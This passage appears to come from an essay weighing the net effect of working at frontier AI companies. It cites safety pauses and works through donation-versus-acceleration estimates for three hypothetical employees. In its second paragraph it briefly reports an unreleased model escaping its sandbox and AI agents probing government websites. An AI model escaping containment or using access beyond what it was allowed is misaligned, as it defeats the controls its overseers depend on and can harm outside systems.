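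The companies' recent behaviour gives some evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay wasn't a response to an incident, and the commenter who suggested the 80% and 60% figures noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A sceptic wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to other work anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic also chose the delay after dropping its promise to pause, so the delay is better evidence of what its current leaders want than of what they would do if stopping meant losing the lead.

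OpenAI also paused frontier training in August 2026, when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*), and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use the models, and protections against misuse after release.

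Those pauses count in OpenAI's favour, but several of its senior safety staff resigned in 2024, reportedly because their team hadn't received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. Anthropic's record also has problems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, discusses training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

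There is less recent public evidence of this kind about Google DeepMind. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. Its reviewers criticised the latter three for gradually reversing their bans on military use. A grade above failing is weak praise, and the institute's founder and its president both signed the statement against Anthropic.

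The pauses suggest that safety and security findings can sometimes stop a training run, which is encouraging for people who do that work. They are less encouraging for capabilities engineers, whose work resumes when the pause ends. Shareholders may also become less patient with pauses. Critics told NPR that going public will test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Lifland thinks that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably needs an agreement with China, which neither company can secure alone. An employee who shares this view should judge a company mainly by whether it helps bring about that agreement.

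### Three employees

The cases below apply the net-effect formula, leave out any benefit from the company's good influence, and measure everything in minutes of preparation time per year. They treat an extra year of preparation as worth a $10 billion gift to AI safety, so about $19,000 buys one minute. They also assume that each of the three people would have given $20,000 a year anyway, and that indirect costs start at zero.

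A capabilities researcher earns $550,000 and gives 50%. The extra gift is $255,000, which buys 13.4 minutes. The work speeds up AI by 18 minutes, of which 70% would not have happened anyway:

Net effect = 13.4 − (18 × 0.7) = +0.8 minutes

The result becomes negative if indirect costs exceed about $15,000 a year, or if an extra year is worth slightly more than assumed, since the break-even value is about $10.6 billion. If a year is worth $22 billion, the result is −6.5 minutes. If the gift consists of shares that reach charities after the field has grown fourfold, it is −9.2 minutes. If 80% of the work would have happened anyway, the result rises to +9.8 minutes.

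A salesperson earns an assumed $300,000 and gives 20%. The extra $40,000 buys 2.1 minutes. Staff outside research account for about 7 minutes each, and salespeople are easier to replace, so suppose that 40% of the effect is extra:

Net effect = 2.1 − (7 × 0.4) = −0.7 minutes

Giving a quarter of the pay instead of a fifth would make the net effect positive. Which customers the salesperson wins matters much more. If they only win business from another frontier company, the harm is close to zero and nearly all the good done by the donations is a net gain. If they bring in $3 million a year that no AI company would otherwise have received, the company raises and spends about $2.1 million more, which speeds up AI by about 11 minutes. The net effect is then about −9 minutes, and the salesperson would have to give away most of their pay to offset it.

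A safety researcher earns $550,000 and gives 10%. The extra $35,000 buys 1.8 minutes. Suppose that the research does as much good as a $200,000 grant, or 10.5 minutes, and also speeds up AI by 2 minutes. The harm is then 2 − 10.5 = −8.5 minutes, which is a benefit. If 70% of it would not have happened anyway:

Net effect = 1.8 − (−8.5 × 0.7) = +7.8 minutes

If the research achieves nothing, the donations barely outweigh the 2 minutes of acceleration, and the result is +0.4. If the job instead turns into product work that does nothing for safety and speeds up AI by 9 minutes, half as much as the capabilities researcher does, the result is −4.5. A researcher who can't tell which job they would get needs the good version to be at least 37% likely for the job to be worth taking. The critic who gave OpenAI's safety jobs a 25% chance of doing more good than harm should therefore turn this one down,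 despite the donations.

The table compares each of them with someone who has a similar job outside the frontier companies and gives away the same share of pay. The outside salesperson sells payroll software, and the outside safety researcher does equally good research at a nonprofit.

| Employee | Pay | Effect of extra gift | Effect of work | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | $550,000 | +13.4 | −12.6 | +0.8 |
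| Trader | $550,000 | +13.4 | −0.2 | +13.2 |
| AI company salesperson | $300,000 | +2.1 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Payroll software salesperson | $250,000 | +1.6 | about 0 | +1.6 |
| AI company safety researcher | $550,000 | +1.8 | +6.0 | +7.8 |
| Nonprofit safety researcher | $200,000 | 0 | +7.4 | +7.4 |

The table shows almost no difference between the two safety researchers, so the choice between them depends on factors it leaves out. Access to the strongest models could improve the company researcher's work, while the nonprofit researcher is freer to publish results that embarrass a company.

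The capabilities researcher could do more good than the +0.8 minutes by taking any harmless job that pays more than about $70,000 and giving away half the salary. If an extra year to prepare is worth only $1.85 billion, though, the harmless job would have to pay about $460,000. An engineer who couldn't find one would then do more good at the AI company, provided the good only has to outweigh the harm.
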